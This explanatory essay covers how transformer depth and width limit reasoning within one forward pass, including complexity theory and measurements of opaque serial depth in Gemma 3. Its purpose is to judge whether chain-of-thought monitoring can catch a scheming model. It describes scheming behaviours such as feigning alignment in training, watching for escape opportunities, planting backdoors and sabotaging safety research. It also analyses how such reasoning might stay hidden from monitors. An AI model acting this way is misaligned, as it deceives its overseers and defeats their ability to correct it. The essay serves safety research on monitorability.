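# Depth, width and serial computation in frontier transformers, and the cost of strategic reasoning inside a forward pass

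## How a transformer spends its steps, and why it matters for scheming

Nearly all large language models, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini series, are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next token. The developer fixes the number of layers before training begins, so every token gets the same number of sequential processing steps, whether the next word is obvious or would take a person an hour to work out. Models get around this limit by writing out intermediate results as tokens, then using those tokens as input for further steps, which researchers call chain of thought.

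The limit matters for AI safety because people can read what a model writes but very little of what goes on inside its layers. One worry is scheming, in which a model behaves well in training, or whenever somebody is watching, to gain power for other ends later. A scheming model has to do some reasoning about its own situation that an honest model can skip. If that reasoning is too long to fit between one written token and the next, part of it has to appear in the text, where a monitor might catch it; otherwise, the text may look harmless throughout. How much fits depends on the network's depth (the number of layers) and width (how many numbers represent each token).

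### Layers, width and the residual stream

The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the input, then passes the vectors through a series of layers. The length of each vector is the model's width. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a width of 12,288 and 96 layers (Brown et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies a weighted mix of what their vectors contain. It does this in many "heads" at once (96 per layer in GPT-3), and each head can pick out different tokens and copy different information. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector (four times as long in GPT-3), applies a simple function to each number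 in it (these are the "neurons"), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width.

Both blocks add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so after any layer the vector is the original plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. What layer 5 adds stays available to layer 80 unless a layer in between removes it.

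The residual stream has limited room, though. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and there are about as many neurons above. Elhage and colleagues expect this space to be in very high demand, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do little except clear out old information. Different computations inside the model therefore compete for width, much as they compete for layers.

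After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from the input to these probabilities is called a forward pass. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

### Counting parameters and operations

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them sit in the matrices of the two blocks. Write *d* for the width. An attention block has four matrices of size *d* × *d*: three prepare the comparison and the copying, and the fourth puts the result back into the residual stream. A feed-forward block has two matrices of size *d* × 4*d*. That makes 4*d*² + 8*d*² = 12*d*² per layer, and for the whole model

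parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) use this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It leaves out small terms and the embedding tables, which hold the initial vector for each token. For GPT-3 it gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion parameters, compared with the 175.0 billion that Brown and colleagues report. The embedding tables account for most of the difference.

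By the formula, the parameter count grows in proportion to depth and to the square of width. The smallest model in the GPT-3 family has 12 layers and a width of 768. The largest has 8 times the layers and 16 times the width, so by the formula it has 8 × 256 = 2,048 times the parameters. Only the factor of 8 comes from a longer chain of steps, while the factor of 256 comes from making each step wider.

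The computation per token is roughly proportional to the parameter count. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, plus a term for comparing the token with the rest of the text. For GPT-3, that is roughly 350 billion operations per token. The comparison term adds less than 2%, even when the 2,048-token context window is full.

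All of this holds for a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts. A layer in such a model holds many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The number of operations per token depends on the active parameters, meaning those the token uses, and the total number of parameters can be many times larger. Because the experts in a layer run in parallel, adding more of them makes the model bigger without adding layers.

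### Which way information can travel

We can picture the computation as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. A token's vector at layer 61 depends on the layer-60 vectors of that token and the tokens before it. Information can therefore move straight up, or up and to the right. It cannot move down, or left, since attention in these models covers only earlier tokens.

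Suppose a 96-layer model reaches some conclusion at layer 60 while processing the tenth token. It can use that conclusion when processing any later token, but only from layer 61 upwards. To reason from the conclusion using all 96 layers, the model has to write it out as a token and read it back in at the first layer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several institutes, bases its case for monitoring on the fact that any long enough chain of serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through the written text. The text is the only working memory that leads back to the early layers. If a 96-layer model such as GPT-3 writes 100 tokens, it can run a chain of 9,600 layers, but the chain passes through a word or part of a word every 96 layers. Each token also carries little information,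 less than 16 bits for a vocabulary of about 50,000, while the residual stream in GPT-3 holds 12,288 numbers.

A longer prompt barely lengthens the chain of unreadable serial steps in a forward pass, because the model processes the extra tokens side by side, each through the same 96 layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, work out the small increase that comes from attention. Attention has to add up contributions from all the earlier tokens, and adding *T* numbers in pairs takes about log₂ *T* rounds, so going from a thousand tokens to a million adds about ten rounds per layer. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate that for a model of width 4,000, going from one token to a billion would less than double the length of the chain. They also treat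 a whole written-out answer as no deeper than one forward pass, because opaque serial depth measures the longest stretch of computation between readable points.

The transformer was designed partly to keep the chain of serial steps short. In the convolutional networks that came shortly before it, the number of operations needed to relate two words grew with the distance between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, made that number constant and described reducing sequential computation as a goal. Recurrent networks, an older family, pass a hidden state from each token to the next, so their chain of unwritten steps grows with every token. The transformer gives up that growing chain in order to process all the tokens of a training text at once.

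Korbak and colleagues' argument guarantees that some of the reasoning behind a hard task appears in the text, but not which part, so a model might write out the innocent portion and do the incriminating portion in its layers. The argument also doesn't cover reasoning short enough to fit in a single pass. They think the gravest kinds of misbehaviour, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably do need long reasoning, because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call this an open question. They also expect the guarantee to weaken as models become able to do more complex reasoning without writing. How much a monitor can rely on the guarantee therefore depends largely on how long a chain of reasoning scheming needs, and on what a model gives up by running it.

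### The speed argument against scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, a book-length report from Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2023) asks whether ordinary training methods would produce schemers. He puts the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is somewhat better than human level. He bases a fair part of this estimate on a counting argument. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to perform well in training, so as to keep its goals intact and gain power afterwards. The goals that would lead to good performance without such a plan are much more specific. A related argument from simplicity is that, because so many goals could motivate scheming, training can settle on one that takes few parameters to encode.

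The speed argument, by contrast, counts against scheming. Schemers have to do reasoning that other models don't, and training may favor models that spend that effort on the task. According to Carlsmith, a schemer first has to get from "I want this long-term thing" to "I should do well in training". It then has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, and get the answer right even though its overseers may stage false opportunities. Some schemers would also work against their overseers in the meantime, for instance by planting backdoors in code or deliberately doing poor safety research. Carlsmith calls this early undermining, and it requires both the sabotage and a cover story that survives scrutiny.

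These parts require very different amounts of reasoning. He thinks deciding to play along takes little, since the model only has to notice that it will serve its goals better by avoiding modification now and getting power later. The checking seems harder, at least for models not far above human level that face constant audits and tests. He compares it to judging whether the moment is right for a coup in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to lure people into one and control much of what they see. Early undermining takes the most reasoning. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only had to seem loyal could act exactly like a loyal employee, whereas a saboteur would have to act differently. But a schemer can choose not to sabotage anything, and one far more capable than the people it deceives may find all of this easy, like an adult playing a bluffing game with children.

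Carlsmith then makes a rough estimate, based on an argument he heard from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and just under 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, and the network starts its task only after deciding, scheming uses up about 0.1% of the computation. He also supposes that a trillion-parameter model devotes at most 1% of its capacity to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, so a schemer with a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters. He finds it strange to expect such a small saving in parameters to outweigh a loss in computation that is proportionally a thousand times larger.

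His calculation is less certain than its precise ratio suggests, as he acknowledges. It compares a share of computation with a share of parameters, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other; he invites readers who know the architectures better to suggest one. The figure of ten steps also favors the schemer. Ten thousand steps over 1,000 layers is ten steps per layer, so the entire decision would have to fit inside a single layer. If each step of the reasoning took its own layer, the decision would use 1% of the layers in his imaginary network, and about 10% of GPT-3's 96 layers. Both figures strengthen the speed argument, provided that the task really has to wait for this reasoning.

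He gives the argument modest weight. His best guess is that a schemer loses more in speed than it gains in simplicity. But he thinks both effects could easily be "in the noise" compared with ordinary choices such as how much scratch space a model gets or when its developers stop training, and he finds none of the arguments of this type "highly forceful". Whether such small effects matter depends on how hard training optimises, because a process with a lot of slack won't select on a difference of 0.1%.

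Carlsmith is more interested in the possibility that developers could deliberately make strategic reasoning a greater disadvantage for a scheming model. They could put models under time pressure, limit their computation, or make them plan in text that people can read. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists more direct methods, in which training would penalise the size of the network, the average computation per task, or an estimate of the circuit's depth. A penalty strong enough to hurt a schemer may also hurt everything else the model does, and Carlsmith concedes that some of these measures come close to just using weaker models.

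### What extra reasoning costs when every pass takes the same time

The word "speed" suggests that a schemer's forward passes would take longer. In a standard transformer they can't. GPT-3 performs its 350 billion or so operations on every token, whatever those operations happen to compute, and a pass that contains a plot against the developer finishes at the same moment as one that doesn't. Training searches over parameter values for a network whose size and running time the developer has already settled. A preference for quick computation therefore has nothing to act on inside the pass. (Written reasoning is different. Extra thoughts there cost extra tokens, and a penalty on length would bite.)

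Carlsmith says speed might matter in two ways. Training might favour fast computation for its own sake, or the extra reasoning that scheming requires might lower the model's reward. A forward pass has a fixed length, so only the second can apply. Scheming lowers the reward if it uses layers or width that the task could have used and the model does the task worse as a result.

The rough sum assumes that the scheming and the task have to be computed one after the other, so that scheming takes extra layers. But a schemer that isn't sabotaging anything mostly behaves like a reward-seeking model until a real opportunity comes along. It can start work on the task in the first layer and check for opportunities in parallel, as long as the result of the check arrives in time to change the output. The check then uses some attention heads, some neurons and some room in the residual stream, but perhaps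 no extra layers. Carlsmith lists this among the gaps in his calculation and credits the point to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI control. Room in the residual stream may be scarce, if Elhage and colleagues are right about the demand for it, but developers add more whenever they make a model wider.

Early undermining probably doesn't parallelise so well. To write a function with a flaw that a reviewer would miss, a model needs at least a rough idea of the correct function, then a suitable flaw, then some estimate of what the reviewer will look for. Each step builds on the one before, so the chain needs layers in addition to those the task itself takes.

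The decision to play along may eventually need no steps at all, because training could store the conclusion "do well here" directly in the parameters. Carlsmith points out that the decision would then add to the model's complexity but no longer to its computation time. He adds that once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might keep the conclusion and remove the long-term goal that led to it. The check for opportunities is harder to store because the answer depends on the current situation.

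A model also has spare capacity on easy tokens, where the next word is nearly certain and most of the 96 layers contribute little. It could in principle use those passes to compute something else, which later tokens could retrieve through attention. But later tokens can use a result from layer 60 only from layer 61 onward, so a thousand easy tokens add a lot of room for parallel computation without allowing a longer chain of serial steps.

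Carlsmith reports in a footnote that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks of bigger models as having more computation available, and expects scaling to tilt training further towards simple algorithms and away from fast ones. If he is right, the speed argument weakens with every generation. But this view treats computation as one quantity, while the parameter formula separates depth from width. If a piece of reasoning needs a fixed number of operations and layers, its share of the operations falls by a factor of about 2,000 between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models, but its share of the layers falls only by a factor of eight. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth has grown only slowly in open-weight models since then. A schemer that mainly needs spare computation alongside the task gains from almost everything developers do to make models larger, while one that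 needs a long chain of inferences gains from very little of it. Depth may therefore still limit silent strategic reasoning as models grow.

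## Theory: what a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

Some reasoning that takes a hundred steps on paper can be done in fewer rounds, because many of the steps can happen at the same time. Adding a hundred numbers takes 99 additions, but a team that adds them in pairs needs only seven rounds. If a schemer's reasoning can be split up this way, a few dozen layers could do a great deal of it. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they need, offers some ways to tell which problems can be done in parallel.

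### Circuits, and problems that resist parallel work

The main tool is the Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each read some bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how long the work takes when as much as possible runs in parallel. Theorists study how both grow with the input length *n*. They usually allow the size to be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

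Three classes of problems matter for transformers:

- AC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits solve at constant depth, so the depth stays the same however long the input gets. AND and OR gates may read any number of bits.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count.
- NC¹ restricts gates to two inputs but lets the depth grow in proportion to log *n*, so doubling the input length adds a fixed number of steps.

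AC⁰ lies strictly inside TC⁰, which lies inside NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is also strictly smaller than NC¹, but according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), this remains a fundamental open problem.

Adding *n* numbers is in TC⁰. A circuit with majority gates can do it in a constant number of layers, whereas adding the numbers in pairs takes log *n* rounds.

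Following five cups through a long shuffle seems harder. Each move puts the cups in a new order (a permutation), and the task is to give the order after *n* moves. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a TC⁰ circuit for it would make the two classes equal. Two moves in a row amount to a single move, so a circuit can repeatedly merge moves in pairs and finish in about log₂ *n* rounds rather than *n* steps.

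Even circuits whose depth grows like some power of log *n* seem unable to evaluate an arbitrary circuit from a list of its gates. This problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If circuits this shallow could solve it, they could solve everything in P. Theorists call the class of problems that these shallow circuits can solve NC, and most doubt that it equals P.

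### What one forward pass can do, and what writing adds

A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a constant-depth circuit, because a longer prompt makes the computation wider but adds no layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves two limits on what one forward pass can solve, both of which let the width grow polynomially with the prompt's length. If every number inside the model has a fixed number of bits, one forward pass can solve only problems in AC⁰. If the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the prompt's length, and the numbers are fixed-point (they have no exponent), the limit is TC⁰. It is an open question whether the TC⁰ limit also holds for floating-point numbers at that precision, with rounding after every addition.

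Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16, which fits the AC⁰ version. But log₂ of a million is only about 20, close to 16, so the TC⁰ version is probably the better description at the prompt lengths people use.

A transformer can get past the limit of its fixed depth by writing intermediate tokens. Li and colleagues prove that with *T* written steps, a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit of *T* gates, for any *T* polynomial in the input length *n*. Constant precision is enough, and the width only has to grow like log *n*. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. The vector that marks a token's position also stores the type of the next gate and which two earlier tokens it reads. Attention fetches those two bits, the feed-forward block computes the gate, and the model writes the result. The next pass reads that result in at the first layer, so the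 circuit can be much deeper than the model. The theorem allows different weights for every input length, and it establishes only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

Very short chains of thought add almost no computational power. If a model writes about log₂ *n* binary tokens for an input of length *n*, only about *n* different chains are possible. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written, so the model stays in the same complexity class. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, while a number proportional to the input length adds real power.

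Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on permutations of five items. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, no better than guessing one position out of five. With a chain that listed the running result after each move, they solved the task. As a control, the researchers trained other models to predict the same running results as extra targets, but didn't let them read the results back in. These models did much worse on the serial tasks, especially when they had few layers, so the benefit came from the extra serial steps and not only from richer training data.

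A class like TC⁰ describes the worst case: if a problem lies outside it, every constant-depth circuit fails on some inputs, but perhaps only on rare ones. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, look at averages instead. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit reaches on typical inputs. Suppose somebody replaces a model's chain of thought with filler, or with a restatement of the question. Their theorem then limits the model's accuracy to the ceiling, however its developers trained it. For long products of even permutations of five items, the ceiling is the accuracy of a random guess, one in 60. (This must depend on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, since an unconditional proof would settle that question.)

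Their experiments fit the theorem. Four-layer models trained with a chain solved products of 8 to 128 permutations, then fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. On competition mathematics, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy without their chains. Nobody knows how much competition mathematics a single pass can do, and this drop is weak evidence about it, because a model that has learned to work with a chain may do badly without one even where a single pass could have found the answer.

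### Doubling: a thousand hops in eleven layers

Some tasks look more serial than they are. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies one such task, *k*-hop lookup. In each hop, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token that followed it. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the most recent *a* before the final one is followed by *b*, so the first hop leads to that *b*. The most recent *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so the second hop leads to that *c*.

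The obvious method follows the hops one at a time, so eight hops take eight lookups in a row. But all the tokens can prepare parts of the route at the same time:

- In layer 1, every token records which token came before it.
- In layer 2, every token finds the place one hop away.
- In layer 3, every token looks at that place and copies the destination stored there, which is two hops away from the start.
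- In layer 4, the same operation gives four hops, and in layer 5 it gives eight.

In general the method takes ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. A thousand hops take 11 layers and a million take 21. One attention head per layer is enough, and the width doesn't have to grow with *k*. The proof assumes about log *n* bits of precision and lets each layer apply any function to an individual token. Only the last token's answer matters, so nearly all of the lookups are wasted, but they add no layers.

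Small transformers learn something like this method from examples. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on up to 16 hops, and each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle. The trained models' attention patterns also matched the intermediate steps of the construction. Writing tokens is much less efficient for this task, because a one-layer transformer needs to write at least *k* of them unless it is very wide.

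The argument that about log *k* layers are also necessary is based on comparing a transformer to a cluster of computers that exchange messages in rounds, with each layer corresponding to a fixed number of rounds. It assumes the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which is that such a cluster needs about log *n* rounds to tell a ring of *n* nodes from two rings of *n*/2 nodes. The argument applies to models whose width times number of heads is somewhat below *k*.

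Doubling also works for the five cups. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs a transformer that follows any process with a fixed, finite set of states through *n* moves, using 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 moves and 80 layers for 262,144. A looped version, which repeats the same eight layers, needs roughly twice the depth.

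Extra width is an inefficient substitute for extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ if its width grows polynomially with the input length, and that adding blank padding tokens doesn't change this. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to track a long shuffle.

They tested this by training models on even permutations of five items and recording the longest sequence each model followed with at least 95% accuracy. At a width of 512, every 4.8 extra layers doubled that length. Their fitted line rises from about 23 moves with six layers to about 310 with 24, well above the 16 moves the construction guarantees at 24 layers. With depth held at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven moves. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width in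 the hundreds of trillions to match the 24-layer one.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) proves a similar asymmetry for prediction error. Widening the model shrinks the error from insufficient width towards zero, but it does not remove the error on examples that need more depth than the model has. The proof assumes that the available depth is proportional to the number of layers, so it does not establish how much reasoning each layer can do.

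Merrill and Sabharwal's other main example, deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a network, is closer to ordinary reasoning. An argument has this structure when each conclusion follows from a single earlier one. Their construction takes 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers for *n* nodes, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes. But it also needs *n*³ padding tokens, which is more than two million for 128 nodes. A context of a million tokens fits at most 99 nodes, so context length limits the construction well before the number of layers does. The construction also needs some attention heads that can attend to later tokens, which GPT-style models don't have.

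### Which of these limits have proofs

The AC⁰ limit is unconditional. It means, for example, that a constant-precision transformer can't tell in one pass whether an arbitrarily long string contains an odd number of 1s. Most of the stronger limits depend on conjectures that have been very hard to prove. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), nobody has an explicit lower bound against TC⁰ circuits deeper than a small constant.

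Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, avoid this obstacle by using the one-way flow of information between tokens in GPT-style models. (In *k*-hop lookup that's no handicap, because every hop points backwards.) They prove, without any conjecture, that a transformer with *L* layers can't apply *L* functions from a long prompt in sequence if

heads × dimension × bits of precision ≤ *n* to the power 2^(−4*L*)

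With two layers, the exponent is only 1/256. Even a single attention head that handles 64 numbers of 16 bits each makes the left-hand side 1,024, so the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 10^770 tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) likewise concludes that the bound does not apply at any physically possible context length, and uses it only as motivation.

The conjectures may not stay open for long. In November 2026 OpenAI proved a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices, a problem that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP. In his blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), written that week, he says he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, disagrees. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational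 Complexity, he argues that nobody has a good approach to the problem and that applying language models to it won't change that.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle the questions that matter for transformers, because it would show that some NP problems lie outside P, while five-cup tracking, network paths and circuit evaluation all lie inside it. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists OpenAI's results as of 7 October, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their headings mentions TC⁰ versus NC¹ or the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture.

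### From shuffled cups to plans

Doubling depends on merging two steps before knowing where the first one starts. This is easy for five cups, because the merged move is another ordering of five items. For a process with 30 bits of memory, a table of what two steps do to every starting state has about a billion entries. A model planting a subtle bug has the same difficulty, since it could not feasibly prepare a flaw for every function it might have written.

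Merrill and Sabharwal point out that unless NC equals P, even depth that grows as a power of log *n* isn't enough to solve P-complete problems. One of these is drawing conclusions from rules of the form "if A and B, then C". So doubling shortens arguments in which every step has one premise, but not, in general, those whose steps combine several.

Planning under uncertainty is among the harder problems. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for a Markov decision process is P-complete. Such a process consists of a list of situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each other situation, and rewards or penalties along the way. The problem parallelises well when every action has only one possible outcome.

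They also considered a planner that can't fully observe which situation it is in, as when a schemer has to tell a real opportunity from a staged one. That version is PSPACE-complete, and most theorists believe such problems are far harder than anything in P. A problem that hard would be beyond written reasoning too, because polynomially many written tokens only give a model the power of polynomial-size circuits. With or without a scratchpad, a schemer would have to settle for a decent plan, and finding one needn't be as hard as finding the best plan.

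These theorems describe what happens as the input grows without limit, so they don't rule out any particular short plan. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no 120-layer model can follow arbitrarily long shuffles, but by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 60 layers are enough for 8,192 moves and 120 layers are enough for 268 million.

Fixed depth seems to restrict planning more, though planning is still feasible over short horizons. A planner that looks a fixed number of moves ahead can work backwards, valuing every situation at the final move, using those values to choose the best action one move earlier, and so on. Each stage needs a weighted sum for every action and a comparison between the actions. A transformer can do this for all situations in parallel if it has room to represent them. If, for illustration, each stage takes three layers, 60 layers would be enough to plan 20 moves ahead, and 120 layers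 would be enough for 40. At the same rate, Carlsmith's ten steps for deciding to play along would take 30 of GPT-3's 96 layers.

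## Counting the serial steps in a real model

The theorems describe how depth must grow as inputs get longer, but not how many serial steps a particular model can run between one written token and the next. Counting layers gives a rough estimate, but layers differ. Attention takes more steps than a plain matrix multiplication, some models normalise their vectors more often than others, and it isn't always clear what should count as a layer in a new design. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed counting gates instead, as complexity theorists do.

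### The longest path between readable tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole model as a circuit in which every wire carries one number at a fixed precision. A gate can combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger of the two. It can also apply a smooth function, or one made of smooth pieces, to a single number. Each gate counts as one step. (Multiplying two 16-bit numbers really takes several rounds of AND and OR gates, but that cost depends only on the precision, so they absorb it into the unit.)

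They then mark the points in the circuit that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the number of gates on the longest path that doesn't go through a readable point on the way.

Since a gate takes at most two inputs, a circuit has to add a long list of numbers in pairs, which takes log₂ *n* steps for *n* numbers, rounded up. No arrangement of two-input gates can be faster, because after *k* steps a result depends on at most 2^*k* inputs. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, has a width of 1,152, so a sum over its width takes 11 steps. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, and all the outputs can be computed in parallel. A matrix multiplication with 1,152 inputs therefore takes 12 steps (one for the multiplications and 11 for the additions), however many outputs it has.

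Many circuits compute the same function, some of them needlessly deep, so the definition uses the shallowest one. It allows only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that restriction, a giant table listing the output for every possible input could replace a very deep network.

Finding the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as a model is intractable in practice, because it would mean ruling out every alternative. But any circuit that computes that function gives an upper bound on the model's depth. Published figures are bounds of this kind, and a cleverer construction can lower them.

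### Gemma 3 by hand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds for the Gemma 3 family. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the calculations from the models' code, then checked them.

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and in the other four it covers the whole context of up to 32,768. One of the 22 takes 169 steps:

- Four normalisations, one before and one after each block, take 68. Each rescales the vector to a standard size, with one step to square the numbers, 11 to add up the squares and five to finish the rescaling.
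- Attention takes 71, of which 18 are for two sums over 512 tokens.
- The feed-forward block takes 28.
- Adding the two blocks' outputs to the residual stream takes 2.

A layer that attends to the whole context takes 181 serial steps, because its two sums over tokens need 15 rounds each instead of nine. Converting the input token to a vector and the final vector to output scores takes another 48. The total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

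Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they derived by hand, because it misses shortcuts. For example, if a model sums six products and then adds a constant, the program counts five steps, but including the constant in the sum reduces this to four.

| Model | Layers | Width | Steps, by hand | Steps, by program | Steps per layer, by hand |
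|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 5,728 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 7,958 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 11,268 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 14,856 | 188 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.4 times the layers and 2.6 times the steps.

### Natural-language-rooted tokens and stronger gates

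Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are readable. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what passes through a point, or looking at what training optimised that point to do. This decision can affect the result more than the rest of the calculation. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, writes a block of text by revising it over many rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) get 23,571 steps if the states between rounds count as readable and 608,016 if they don't.

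Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set a stricter rule in work they first published in September 2026. They count a point as readable only if it is natural-language-rooted, which has three requirements:

- Pre-training must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code and images qualify as well as text.
- The developer must not have expanded what the model can output there, for example by adding new symbols without a human meaning or by letting it pass on whole vectors.
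- The developer must not have changed the model so that it reads the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its own internal vectors.

They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. Ordinary later training doesn't affect it, and that includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Even if such training garbles the written reasoning, the tokens still count as readable. A company can therefore calculate NLS depth before training a model, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow what the model writes.

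Sheffield and colleagues also allow stronger gates, which can compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. A circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. They prefer a fixed ceiling because "polynomial" has a clear meaning only for a family of growing networks, not for a single model. The model's parameters are constants inside the gates, so a single gate can multiply two numbers by their weights, add the products and apply an activation function, which would take three steps under the earlier rules. The circuit may also round numbers differently or reorder sums, as long as the model's outputs stay materially the same.

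These rules reduce the count for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 steps to 1,954. Some of the saving comes from fusing several simple operations into one gate, and some comes from packing two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers onto each wire, which lets a gate start a sum with four of them. Together, fusing and packing cut a matrix multiplication with 1,152 inputs from 12 steps to 10.

Most of the saving comes from normalisation, which accounts for about four-fifths of the 96 steps saved in each sliding-window layer. Normalisation mainly multiplies a whole vector by a single number, so the circuit can start the next matrix multiplication on the unscaled vector, compute that number at the same time, and apply it afterwards.

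| Part of Gemma 3 1B | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with its normalisations, 512-token window | 106 | 45 |
| Feed-forward block with its normalisations | 63 | 28 |
| One sliding-window layer (22 of these) | 169 | 73 |
| One full-context layer (4 of these) | 181 | 79 |
| Input and output | 48 | 32 |
| Whole model | 4,490 | 1,954 |

So the same network can have 5,728, 4,490 or 1,954 steps, depending on the method. A company that announced a depth of 5,000 for a secret model would tell outsiders very little. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the depths of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to have third parties verify the reports. It recommends giving each depth as a multiple of some open-weight model's depth, worked out in the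 same way. (Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model.)

### Doubling the width and doubling the layers

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width and *S* the context length in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The four log₂ *d* terms come from the matrix multiplications that lead into and out of the two blocks. The log₂ *S* term is attention's sum over the earlier tokens. Of the 17, seven come from comparing tokens within attention heads that handle 128 numbers each, two from the feed-forward block being four times as wide as the residual stream, and the other eight from small operations.

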